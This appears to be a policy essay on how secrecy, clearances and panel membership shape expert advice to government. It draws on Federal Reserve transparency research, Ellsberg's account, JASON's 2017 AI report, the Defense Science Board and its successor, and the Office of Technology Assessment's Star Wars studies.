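*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates how publicity affected the decisions themselves, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It also finds less disagreement after 1993. Disagreement fell by about ten percentage points among governors, from 29 percent, and by about four points among presidents. Yet the paper estimates that publicity made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, although it made them less likely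 to do so in booms and more likely in recessions. In the paper's model, the overall improvement came mainly from members suppressing their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased.

If so, some of the lost dissent was bias that the committee could do without. But the estimate depends heavily on the model, because nobody observes the right interest rate and the researchers had to infer it from the pattern of members' recommendations. They also found a drawback unrelated to conformity, which was that regional presidents responded more to unemployment in their own districts once their words were going to become public. A member of an open committee on AI might likewise pay more attention to an employer or a constituency.

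The five-year delay affects how these results apply to classified advice. Before 1993 the committee already published its votes, but members expected their debate to stay secret for good. Afterwards they expected people to read it five years later. The studies therefore compare permanent secrecy with late publication, and cannot show how members would have spoken to a live audience. Even late publication changed how members spoke, so a delay does not fully preserve candour. But the delay let them discuss sensitive plans without moving the markets the next day, and eventually let outsiders study how they had argued.

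Fehrler and Hughes point out that the Federal Reserve's committee before 1993 resembled the middle row of their table, with public votes and private discussion. In their experiment, making the discussion public too had little effect on the error rate, and Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that it helped the committee. These results suggest that a panel that already publishes its members' positions would lose little accuracy by releasing its debates some years later. A cleared panel could also release its debates after removing what is still classified.

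### How people judge secret information

Secrecy also affects the people who read the advice. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, ran three experiments on whether Americans take secrecy as a sign of quality in foreign policy. In one, participants recommending which foreign political candidates to support gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In the other two, participants rated government documents higher in quality when they were labeled secret.

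The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, by two of the researchers, describes one of the experiments. Participants read two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Both papers had long been declassified, so the researchers could label either one secret or public without changing its text. People also thought a national security decision was wiser when they believed the information behind it was secret.

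A "Top Secret" label is weak evidence that a report is true. Classification levels reflect the harm a leak would cause, and revealing a mistaken report from a valuable source can do as much damage as revealing a correct one. Still, readers who give secret information more weight are not necessarily foolish, because governments spend a lot to collect secrets and some are worth the money.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the three experiments, and the participants were not officials who handle classified papers every day. In related work, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples and argues that statements from unnamed officials can raise support for military action because people infer that it will succeed. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, by contrast, respondents generally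 disliked secret talks. They were more accepting if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made agreement more likely, and less accepting if the government was trying to avoid criticism at home. People who distrust a secret process may well still overrate a secret document.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In *Secrets*, Daniel Ellsberg describes how access to classified information can change the way an official listens. Ellsberg had worked on Vietnam as an analyst at the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Henry Kissinger consulted him in late 1968, shortly before joining the government. Ellsberg recalls telling Kissinger that he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances, for information beyond the top secret material he already knew as a consultant, and that they would make it hard for him to learn from anyone who lacked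 them.

In the passage printed in Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010), Ellsberg describes how an official listening to an uncleared expert reasonably wonders whether the expert would give the same advice after seeing the secret reports. Answering that question is so tiring that the official eventually stops listening. The official also has to hide what the reports contain, so conversation with outsiders becomes a matter of managing what they believe. Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would become "incapable of learning from most people in the world", however much more they knew about their own subjects.

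This account rests on Ellsberg's testimony alone. He published it more than thirty years after the conversation, when he was already famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and he had good reason to think badly of official secrecy. *Who Will Tell the People?*, an otherwise admiring review in The Nation, called his understanding of his relations with other people "at least open to question". But Ellsberg had held such clearances himself and said he had seen the change in his own behaviour as well as in his superiors and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tested the claim on serving officials.

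If Ellsberg was right about even some officials, outsiders will find it hard to correct a cleared panel's mistakes. Suppose the panel reports that a new AI model poses little danger, and uncleared researchers publish evidence that it is dangerous. An official reading both may suspect that the researchers would change their minds if they knew what the panel knows, and the researchers can't prove otherwise. The panel could help by stating which of its conclusions depend on classified facts. The official would then not have that reason to ignore the researchers on the other conclusions.

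## JASON and the Defense Science Board

Ellsberg described how people with clearances stop listening to people without them. A government can try to avoid this by giving clearances to people who work mostly outside government. The Pentagon did so for decades through JASON and the Defense Science Board. JASON's members choose their own colleagues, while the department chose the board's members, many of them from companies that sold to it. Both groups worked partly from secret briefings, so comparing them helps separate the effects of secrecy from the effects of membership.

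### How JASON works

Physicists including Marvin Goldberger, Keith Brueckner and Kenneth Watson founded JASON around 1960 so that scientists of the generation after the wartime leaders could advise the government part-time. Gizmodo's *Pentagon's Independent Science Research Group, the Jasons, Is Set to Disband* reports that JASON dealt mostly with physics at first, later took on artificial intelligence, health care and climate change, and had roughly 50 members in 2019. By May 2026 it had about 70, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

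A study starts when an agency writes down its questions and agrees to pay. Members meet in the San Diego area in the summer, hear briefings from officials and outside scientists, work through the problem and write a report. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, handles everything else. According to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), the Pentagon requires the group's manager to organise four meetings a year, manage members' clearances, including those above Top Secret, and maintain a secure facility for compartmented intelligence. Because a contractor runs the group, FACA does not apply to it.

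Several things protect JASON's independence. Members have university posts and don't need the work. They elect their successors, so an official who disliked the last report cannot replace the people who wrote it. JASON also has many customers. Aftergood (2019) explains in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* that MITRE holds an umbrella contract with the Pentagon, under which almost any agency can order individual studies. Customers have included the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office, the Census Bureau and the Department of Health and Human Services. An agency that resents a finding can stop commissioning studies, but it cannot stop other agencies from commissioning them.

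A drawback of self-selection is that people tend to admire colleagues who think as they do, so a group that elects its own members over sixty years could end up with very similar training and assumptions.

JASON has defended its practice of choosing its own members. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which then oversaw the group, tried to choose its new members, and JASON refused. Physics World reports that the two sides settled the dispute by changing who oversaw the group, after which MITRE answered directly to the Pentagon's head of research.

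### The Vietnam barrier and the nuclear test ban

Two of JASON's most influential studies used secret evidence and turned out very differently. In the summer of 1966, members met near Boston to study the Vietnam War. Officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House briefed them and gave them secret papers. According to extracts in the Pentagon Papers, the scientists concluded that American bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South.

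They proposed a barrier across the supply routes instead. Aircraft would scatter small mines and acoustic sensors over the trails, other aircraft would pick up the signals, and bombers would attack whatever had set off the sensors. The scientists estimated that this would take 20 million small mines a month and cost about $800 million a year.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, ordered work to begin within weeks. The part in Laos, known as Igloo White, ran until early 1973, but supplies kept reaching the South throughout. In 1971 Senate staff reported that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in a year than the US embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam. The scientists had expected the enemy to adapt and had written of a continuing "battle of the barrier", but they had been too hopeful about winning it. They had also hoped the barrier would replace much of the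 bombing, but the government continued both.

The same people, with the same clearances, assessed someone else's programme correctly but misjudged their own invention. Secrecy probably mattered more in the second case, because any engineer or Laos specialist who doubted the sensors had no chance to object before McNamara approved them.

JASON could also oppose ideas that officials favored. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* describes how members were alarmed in 1967 by war games suggesting that nuclear weapons might help in Vietnam, and by a senior officer's remark that it might be good to "toss in a nuke" now and then. Four of them, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, wrote a secret study arguing on purely military grounds that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage and that the United States would suffer badly if the other side also used them. The public could not read the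 study for about 35 years.

In 1995 the Energy Department asked JASON whether the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions. The physicist Sidney Drell led the study, and several veteran weapons designers from the national laboratories took part. The panel concluded that the country could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. It also found that tests too small to set off the fusion reaction that boosts a weapon's first stage would have limited value, which removed a main argument for a treaty that allowed small explosions. President Clinton endorsed a complete ban within days of the findings. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) cites the push for the test ban treaty as one of JASON's major roles.

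The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. For decades afterwards, the laboratories kept certifying the weapons without explosive tests. That supports JASON's conclusion but doesn't prove it, because an explosive test is the most direct way to find out that a weapon has stopped working.

The 1995 panel had several advantages over the one in 1966. It could draw on records of about a thousand American tests, while the 1966 panel was considering a sensor barrier on a scale nobody had tried. Its members included weapons designers, who could correct mistakes that university physicists might miss. JASON also published the panel's summary and conclusions, so opponents of the ban could attack the reasoning even though the data stayed secret.

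### What JASON told the Pentagon about AI in 2017

Questions about frontier AI seem more like those about the barrier than those about the weapons, because they usually concern things that have not happened yet. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) shows how the group handled such questions. The Pentagon's research office asked JASON to explain the then-recent advances to readers with a technical background and to judge how they related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do any intellectual task a human can. It also asked four specific questions: whether the breakthroughs machines needed to acquire general knowledge had happened, whether those needed for reasoning and planning had happened, whether scientists understood human social thinking well enough to build systems that people would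 trust, and whether anyone could verify that AI systems would do what their makers wanted.

Seventeen people briefed the panel over three days in June and July 2016. Nine came from universities and seven from government, mostly from bodies that fund or carry out research, such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Only Peter Norvig of Google came from a company. Nobody came from OpenAI or Google's subsidiary DeepMind, the two best-known companies whose stated aim was AGI. All the briefings were unclassified, and the panel heard nothing about the department's own AI development programmes. JASON named every briefer but left the author field on the cover form blank.

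JASON wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". It attributed these claims to dire predictions about artificial general intelligence, a small research area that was better known than its results warranted. It supported this view by quoting the AI100 panel, a group of prominent researchers convened at Stanford University, which had found no cause for concern about an imminent threat to humankind.

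This was a doubtful description of expert opinion even then. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016, and the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Nearly half wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority. The office's question about verification referred to a January 2015 open letter on keeping AI beneficial, which at least three of JASON's own briefers, Norvig, Thomas Dietterich and Stuart Russell, had signed. Signers did not necessarily agree with Stephen Hawking, whom JASON quoted as saying that full AI could end the human race. But Russell, who was clearly well informed about AI, was already warning publicly about machines that pursue the wrong goals.

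JASON treated worry about extinction from AI as a sign of ignorance. That looked worse after May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. JASON had cited Hinton's papers in its explanation of neural networks and had drawn heavily on a textbook that Bengio co-wrote. Hinton and Bengio's opinion doesn't prove that the danger is real, and experts still disagree about how large it is. But JASON's dismissal was a mistake because it gave readers a reason not to examine the arguments.

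JASON answered "Generally speaking, no" to the office's first question, which was about progress towards AGI. It wrote that the advances were impressive but came one domain at a time, and that they might affect AGI "only modestly". It advised the department to keep its spending on AGI modest.

JASON based this argument on a pattern in the history of AI. People once thought that chess required subtle human strategy, but IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by searching very fast. An article in The New York Times later said that a machine that could beat a human champion at the board game Go would be a sign of something close to real intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one in 2016 using neural networks, massive search and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. JASON inferred that machines could keep achieving famous feats without becoming any more general.

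JASON's assessment was a fair reading of the past, but it was soon out of date. In June 2017, five months after the report's date, researchers at Google described the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Developers found that one large network trained to predict text could translate, answer questions and write computer code, and that it improved at all of these with more data and computing power. By 2026 general-purpose models could complete long software projects and prove new mathematical theorems. Deep learning, which JASON had expected to have a modest effect on generality, produced these models, though people still argue about whether to call them AGI.

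JASON had come close to foreseeing this. It described how to train a network to predict the next word as it read a sentence one word at a time, and it mentioned translation and question answering as uses. It also said that no machine of the time could look at a photograph of a street musician and a passer-by and discuss whether the passer-by would leave a tip, but thought it "by no means impossible" that a large enough set of data on human behaviour would make that possible. JASON did not include these hedges in its recommendations. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists then went further than anything in JASON's conclusions, saying that sentient machines might remain fiction permanently.

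The warnings about checking neural networks have held up much better. JASON used the term "ilities" for qualities such as reliability, accountability and verifiability, which engineers need before they can depend on a system. It thought deep learning was weak on all of them because a trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Engineers therefore cannot work out in advance how it will respond to every input.

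JASON illustrated this with an experiment by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. A network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers calculated which tiny change to each pixel would push the network most towards a different answer, then made those changes. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON thought that some commercial systems might tolerate such errors but that military ones probably could not. It advised the department to test AI systems well outside the conditions their designers expected.

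Researchers have since learned to identify some of what goes on inside a neural network, so JASON's claim that it is impossible to understand exactly how a network works was perhaps too strong. But no developer in 2026 can prove that a frontier model will behave as intended in every situation. Developers and governments run a limited number of tests and hope that the results hold in other situations. The benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 works the same way. Much of today's concern about frontier AI combines this problem with rapid progress in capabilities. JASON was right about the problem but dismissed the fears that depended on rapid progress.

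Some of its other judgments are easier to score.

| What JASON wrote in January 2017 | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Policy, more than technology, was holding back self-driving cars | Wrong: developers needed years more work before they could remove the driver, even in a few cities |
| Deep learning depended on large sets of labelled examples, apart from special cases | True then, but language models soon learned mainly from unlabelled text |
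| Increasingly, only large organisations could do the most advanced research | Right |
| Combinations of neural networks with other methods showed great promise | Largely right, especially for reinforcement learning |
| AI successes would keep moving the boundary between AI and AGI | Right |

A later chapter of JASON's report contradicted the executive summary on self-driving cars. It said that their performance was only then becoming acceptable in easy conditions, and that military ground vehicles would take at least another decade of hard work. The chapter was much closer to the truth, but busy officials are more likely to read the summary.

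Classification cannot explain these errors. JASON used no secret evidence and published its report, and the AI100 panel, which worked in the open, reached the same reassuring conclusion about the near future. The choice of sources seems a better explanation. The briefers came mostly from universities and research agencies, while much of the decisive work was moving into companies. Russell had an afternoon to make his case, but he was not there when the members decided what to write. Talking to more company researchers might not have changed the result, since many of them were also sceptical about AGI in 2016. Because the report was published, anyone can now compare all of it with what happened, which nobody outside government can do with JASON's classified studies.

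### The cancelled contract

JASON's independence depended on a five-year umbrella contract that was due to expire on March 31, 2019. The Pentagon had been taking bids for a new one since November, but it cancelled the competition on March 28. The cancellation letter, printed in Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019), said that the research office now needed only one study, so a new umbrella contract made no economic sense. Other agencies had been using the existing contract to order about 15 studies a year.

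The office of Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, refused to discuss the decision. An official who explained the contract to Aftergood did not know the reason for the decision. Congress found out when Representative Jim Cooper raised the matter at a hearing on April 9. Cooper also noted that the Navy had recently ended its own long-standing research advisory committee.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, had JASON studies under way and stepped in on April 25 with the offer of an eight-month contract starting in June. According to Exchange Monitor, the contract paid for work on cyber security, high-altitude nuclear detection and the ageing of plutonium cores in warheads. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reported that the contract was worth $5 million and that the agency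 later extended it by up to a year. The plutonium study, complete by then, was classified.

Members of both parties in both houses of Congress protested in a letter of May 3, 2019, that cancelling the contract could damage national security by depriving several agencies of "sober and sound advice" (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). They added that Congress itself had long relied on JASON. In December Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group. Lawmakers expected a different office, the one in charge of buying weapons, to manage it (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

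Even then, the Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its next budget, and the House added $3 million for overheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*. In February 2021, MITRE won a new umbrella contract with a ceiling of about $47 million. MITRE was the only bidder, according to HigherGov.

JASON survived because powerful supporters valued its work. No rule protected it, and a newer panel on AI, without sixty years of satisfied clients, might not find such support. JASON's power to choose its own members kept officials from filling it with people they preferred, but one office could still have left those members with nothing to do.

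In May 2026 the Pentagon was again looking for an organisation to manage JASON, because the 2021 contract would expire on August 27. It planned to consider only universities' defence research centres and federally funded research centres, saying the work needed unbiased research. According to HigherGov (2026), the department had placed a one-year order with MITRE in March, worth up to $7 million, for support until the end of February 2027, so JASON's members were not facing another sudden end.

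### Unclassified but unavailable

The agency that pays for a JASON report can withhold it even if nothing in it is classified. In 2016 JASON wrote an unclassified study for the Department of Agriculture on new techniques for evaluating crop production. When someone asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act, department lawyers refused, citing an exemption for advice given to officials before they make a decision.

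"Counterspace", an unclassified 2016 JASON report on a military subject, was also withheld. DARPA rejected an appeal for its release in 2019. It cited the same exemption and said the report contained information covered by arms export controls, the Federation of American Scientists reported.

An agency may have a sensible reason to protect early advice, and the evidence from the Federal Reserve suggests that people argue more freely when they don't expect an audience. But that reason applies more to drafts and discussions than to a finished report by outside scientists. A study of crop forecasting should contain little that would help an enemy. An agency could likewise commission an unclassified assessment of frontier AI from cleared experts, dislike the findings and withhold the report without classifying it.

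### The Defense Science Board and its industry members

The Defense Science Board was older than JASON and much closer to the Defense Department. RedState's *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* (2026) traces it to a recommendation by the second Hoover Commission, a review of how the federal government was organised. The board drew on retired officers and officials, laboratory scientists and executives from defence companies. It studied problems that the department set, including missile defence, and usually met in private.

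The Defense Innovation Board, which the Pentagon created in 2016, drew its members even more heavily from business, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Michael Bloomberg. But it met in public, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*. Its best-known work on AI was a list of ethics principles, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention them.

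In June 2016, the month JASON heard its first AI briefings, the Defense Science Board published its *Summer Study on Autonomy*. Ruth David, a former CIA science director, and Paul Nielsen, head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, led the study. They defined an autonomous system as one that can compose and choose among courses of action to reach its goals, based on its knowledge of the world and itself. The definition covered planning software as well as drones and vehicles.

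The two groups looked at similar technology but emphasised different things. JASON insisted that existing weapons were "not even a small step" towards autonomy in the sense of setting their own goals. The Defense Science Board focused on what the systems could already do. It urged the department to adopt them faster and prepare for enemies to use them too, and it proposed trial projects, including underwater vehicles that clear mines and software that responds to cyber attacks. In a separate 2016 report on undersea vehicles, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, the board noted that a vehicle that can communicate occasionally needs less sophisticated autonomy and carries less risk.

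The board's sense of urgency looks justified by later wars, in which both sides have used large numbers of partly autonomous drones. Like JASON, the board worried about trust. It wanted new methods for testing software that keeps learning after the military deploys it, since a system that passed its tests may later behave differently. But the board thought mainly about systems designed for particular missions, so it offers little guidance on general-purpose models that anyone can use.

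People from industry can tell a panel what companies are building, what it costs, which published tests have become too easy and which recommendations a manufacturer could carry out. JASON's report on AI might have been better with a few of them on the panel. But industry members may have promised their employers to keep the most useful facts secret, and a security clearance does not release them from that promise.

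They may also have a stake in the answer. Nearly everyone at a defence contractor gains if the Pentagon buys more, so advisers from contractors are likely to lean the same way, and adding more of them would not cancel the bias. The direction of bias is harder to predict on AI. An investor in one developer might play down AI's risks in general but emphasise those of a rival's model or of models anyone can download. Academics have interests too. JASON advised the department to maintain a strong portfolio of basic research, the kind of spending that supports university laboratories. The Defense Science Board advised it to adopt autonomous systems faster, which would bring business to contractors. Both recommendations may have been right, but officials should consider who made them.

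Federal conflict-of-interest rules address only part of this problem. Outside members of such a board usually become special government employees, and criminal law bars them from taking part in a particular matter that would affect their own finances. An exemption lets advisory committee members discuss matters that affect a whole industry, if their financial interest comes from an outside job and their employer has no more at stake than its competitors. A software executive can advise the Pentagon to buy more AI, but not to buy the executive's own product. The exemption does not cover shares, so a member with a large investment would normally need a waiver or have to stay out of the discussion.

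Members report their finances, but usually in confidence, so outsiders have to rely on public information about employers and investments. The Center for Public Integrity used such information in 2003 to examine a related group, the Defense Policy Board. It found that nine of the 30 members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defence contracts in 2001 and 2002, according to Responsible Statecraft. This count shows how common the ties were, but to determine whether they changed anyone's advice, an auditor would need to see who argued for what and who recused themselves.

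### The new board

When Secretary Hegseth merged the two boards in January 2026, the Pentagon promised "speed and clarity" in place of overlapping groups. The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board formally took over both missions in February, according to the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). One board is simpler to deal with than two, but the department had been able to compare the advice of two groups with different members and habits. The Department of War described the end of "competing recommendations" as an advantage. However, disagreement between two panels shows officials that at least one is wrong, and they may miss that error if they hear from only one.

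The department controls the new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board much more closely than it controls JASON. Under its charter, the board studies only what the secretary, the deputy secretary or the head of research assigns in writing. The head of research and the secretary's assistant for White House liaison review candidates together, and the secretary or deputy secretary appoints the members. Members serve for one to four years, but the department must renew their appointments annually, so it can drop a critic without giving a reason.

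Secretaries of both parties have used such powers. In 2021 Lloyd Austin dismissed the appointed members of dozens of Pentagon advisory boards at once. In April 2025 Hegseth removed everyone from the Defense Policy Board, saying the department needed fresh thinking. According to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*, Hegseth's later appointees included Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI and SpaceX.

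The new board's 33 members include at least eight retired military officers, along with former officials, scientists and investors. The chair, Milan Nikolich, used to direct research at the Pentagon and came from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the government. James Gosler, a security specialist, came from the same laboratory, according to its press release *Johns Hopkins APL Experts Named*.

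One member, Shaun Maguire, is a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital and led its investments in SpaceX and in xAI, which develops the Grok models, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Shaun Maguire* (2026). Maguire also co-founded a cyber security company with many customers in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and spent three months in Afghanistan as a DARPA contractor. Another member, John Hering, has invested in AI, defence technology and space exploration, according to the board's *John Hering* (2026).

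Such people probably know more about AI companies than most of JASON's briefers did in 2016. If the department asked the board how dangerous frontier models are, Maguire could explain how developers make decisions under pressure from investors. But the board's answer could also affect the value of Sequoia's holdings. The charter requires members to deliberate without conflicts of interest and keeps the board away from individual purchases. Outsiders cannot learn from it how the department would handle a case like this, and they could not see whether a member had stepped aside in a closed meeting.

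So far the board has worked on other subjects, starting with the Kwajalein test site and ways to deliver software faster and more securely. According to the Department of Defense, members were to hear classified briefings and vote on findings and recommendations at the Huntsville meeting in May, so the public could not watch even the final decision. Neither Maguire nor Hering is on an earlier list of 18 members from the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, so they probably joined after that meeting.

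The department announced two more closed meetings, for June 23 to 25 and July 14 to 16. The June meeting was again to cover missile test sites, according to PolicyRisk's *Defense Board's Stealth Session on Missile Upgrades* (2026). The department published the notices for all three meetings on April 13. Under its charter, the board is expected to meet about four times a year, so by mid-April the department had decided to close most of a normal year's meetings.

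## The Office of Technology Assessment and the missile defence dispute

JASON and the Defense Science Board advised the agencies whose programmes they were judging. Congress voted on the money for those programmes but got most of its technical evidence from the officials who wanted to run them. Gregory Kunkle concluded in a 1995 article, summarised in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, that Congress created the office in 1972 mainly to get technical advice from outside the executive branch.

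### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment, according to the office's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). The chair alternated between the two chambers every two years. The board appointed the director, decided which major studies went ahead and reviewed them before release. From 1985 the office could employ up to 143 people, and it also hired many contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

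A full assessment usually began with a request from a committee chair. The staff then convened an advisory panel, typically of 12 to 20 people from universities, industry, labour and consumer groups, which met about three times to criticise the work. As many as 100 outsiders might review the draft. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984) describes how the director sent the final version to the board with a memo listing the reviewers' main criticisms and the staff's answers. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in panels and workshops.

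Panel members did not have to agree with each other or endorse the report, because the office alone was responsible for its contents. A weapons manufacturer and a critic of the weapon could therefore serve on the same panel. The reports set out options for Congress and the likely consequences of each, but did not recommend one. In the Miller Center's *John Gibbons and Lionel Johns Oral History* (2006), Johns, a senior manager at the office, said the staff felt they had succeeded when both sides in a floor debate used their report. Gibbons, the office's director from 1979, recalled that a congressman once rejected a coal study because someone from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, was on the panel, even though the National Coal Association was on it too.

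The law required federal agencies to give the office information on request. Its international security staff had clearances to read classified files, while advisory panels and outside reviewers gave the staff a much wider range of opinion. The office could publish its work unless publication would break security laws or the board chose to withhold information that the Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure.

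### A paper the Pentagon wanted withdrawn

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". The office hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who became secretary of defense in 2015, to assess one part of SDI, the idea of destroying Soviet missiles from space with lasers and other beam weapons.

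According to Warner, Carter had higher clearances than nearly anyone on congressional staffs. In October 1983 he spent three days at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where officials briefed him on Excalibur, a secret project to power an X-ray laser with a nuclear explosion. But in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) wrote that an unclassified paper could give a fully adequate picture, because the physics was well known and the designs were still so vague that secret details made no difference.

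Much of the argument was about how long a defence would have to shoot. A long-range missile is easiest to destroy while its engines are burning, because it is hot, fragile and still carrying all its warheads. The American MX missile burned for three minutes, until it reached an altitude of about 200 kilometres. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile of about the same size could burn out in less than a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried 25 percent less payload. Against this faster missile, a defence designed for the slower one would lose two-thirds of its time to shoot, and some beams could not reach that far down into the atmosphere. The Soviet Union could also attack the defending satellites, build more missiles, or send bombers and cruise missiles instead.

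Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote" that the public should not expect one and the government should not base its policy on one. He left open whether a partial defence would be worthwhile.

Senator Larry Pressler released the paper on April 24, 1984, the day before a hearing on the subject. On June 4, William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, asked the office to withdraw it because of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons asked three people to read the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former head of research at the Pentagon. All three praised the paper and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it, and he followed their advice.

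Most details of this dispute come from Warner, who wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported missile defence. Warner called all three reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence but gave evidence only for Townes. Still, Gibbons had chosen the reviewers himself and took their opinions by telephone, so the review was less independent than it could have been.

The Pentagon's supporters also accused Carter of revealing secrets. According to Warner, an Army official who read the draft informally warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and the SDI office, but Carter and his manager did not seek clearance from either. A Livermore scientist complained to a senator that some of the ideas had never appeared in print. The FBI would not investigate unless the board or an affected agency asked it to. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant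 to ask, because it would have had to say publicly which passages were sensitive. Outsiders therefore could not judge the accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment and the Pentagon later began to draft a standard clearance procedure.

Carter's paper was a background paper, a shorter kind of publication that did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the board. Bypassing the board let the office publish in time for the hearing, but it meant the paper had not gone through the checks that protected the office from charges of bias.

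### The longer studies

The office followed Carter's paper with two full reports in 1985, one on missile defence and one on anti-satellite weapons. They shared an advisory panel that included Carter, a vice president of AT&T Bell Labs and a director from Sandia National Laboratories. Warner estimated that opponents of SDI on the panel outnumbered sympathisers by about four to one. In the anti-satellite report, the office suggested that some mixtures of arms control and unilateral military measures might provide more security than either alone. The missile defence report contained limited technical detail because the new programme had not yet produced a specific design to examine.

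Congress then ordered a study, in classified and unclassified versions, of whether the system could work and survive an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) lists an 18-member panel with senior executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories, and prominent critics. One of the critics, the software engineer David Parnas, had resigned from an SDI advisory panel because he thought nobody could make the system's software trustworthy. The SDI office's chief scientist attended as an observer.

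By then the SDI office planned to deploy the system in three phases, starting with rockets based in space and on the ground. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that this first phase might be ready between 1995 and 2000 if research and production went extraordinarily fast. It might then destroy between a few and "a modest fraction" of the Soviet warheads in an attack. But the Soviet Union could probably adapt existing missiles to attack the satellites with nuclear warheads. OTA also found that the SDI office and its contractors had not seriously studied what would happen if both countries had similar defences in space, in which case each might gain a lot by attacking first.

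The office worried about the software because nobody could test it realistically without a nuclear war. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported in April 1988 that the system would likely "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used. The office itself had written more cautiously of a "significant probability" of such a failure.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) delivered the classified version of its report at the end of August 1987, but the public version did not appear until the following spring. Talks with the Defense Department over what to release made little progress until the SDI office stepped in in November 1987. Staff from OTA and the SDI office revised the whole report until both offices considered it unclassified, but the department still refused to release the last three chapters, which covered ways to defeat the defences and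 their chances of surviving an attack. OTA could print only those chapters' tables of contents and main conclusions.

The Office of Technology Assessment protested that the chapters were general and would give an enemy no new information, and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate". The Pentagon could have replied that Soviet planners would use an official American list of weaknesses to choose which to exploit first. But one of Congress's main questions was whether the system could survive, and without the chapters outside experts could not check the answer.

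### The physicists' study

The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, carried out its own study of beam weapons. The 15 members of its study group came from universities, industry, and government and military laboratories, and had access to classified information. Two foundations each gave $200,000 and the society paid the rest, so the government did not fund the work.

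In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis compared the best performance achieved by then with what a national defence would need.

| Weapon | Demonstrated by 1987 | Estimated need |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride chemical laser | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times more power |
| Iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times more power |
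| Excimer laser, which fires ultraviolet pulses | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 100 megajoules per pulse, 10,000 times more |
| Free electron laser, at a wavelength of one micrometre | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | Average power of at least 1 gigawatt |

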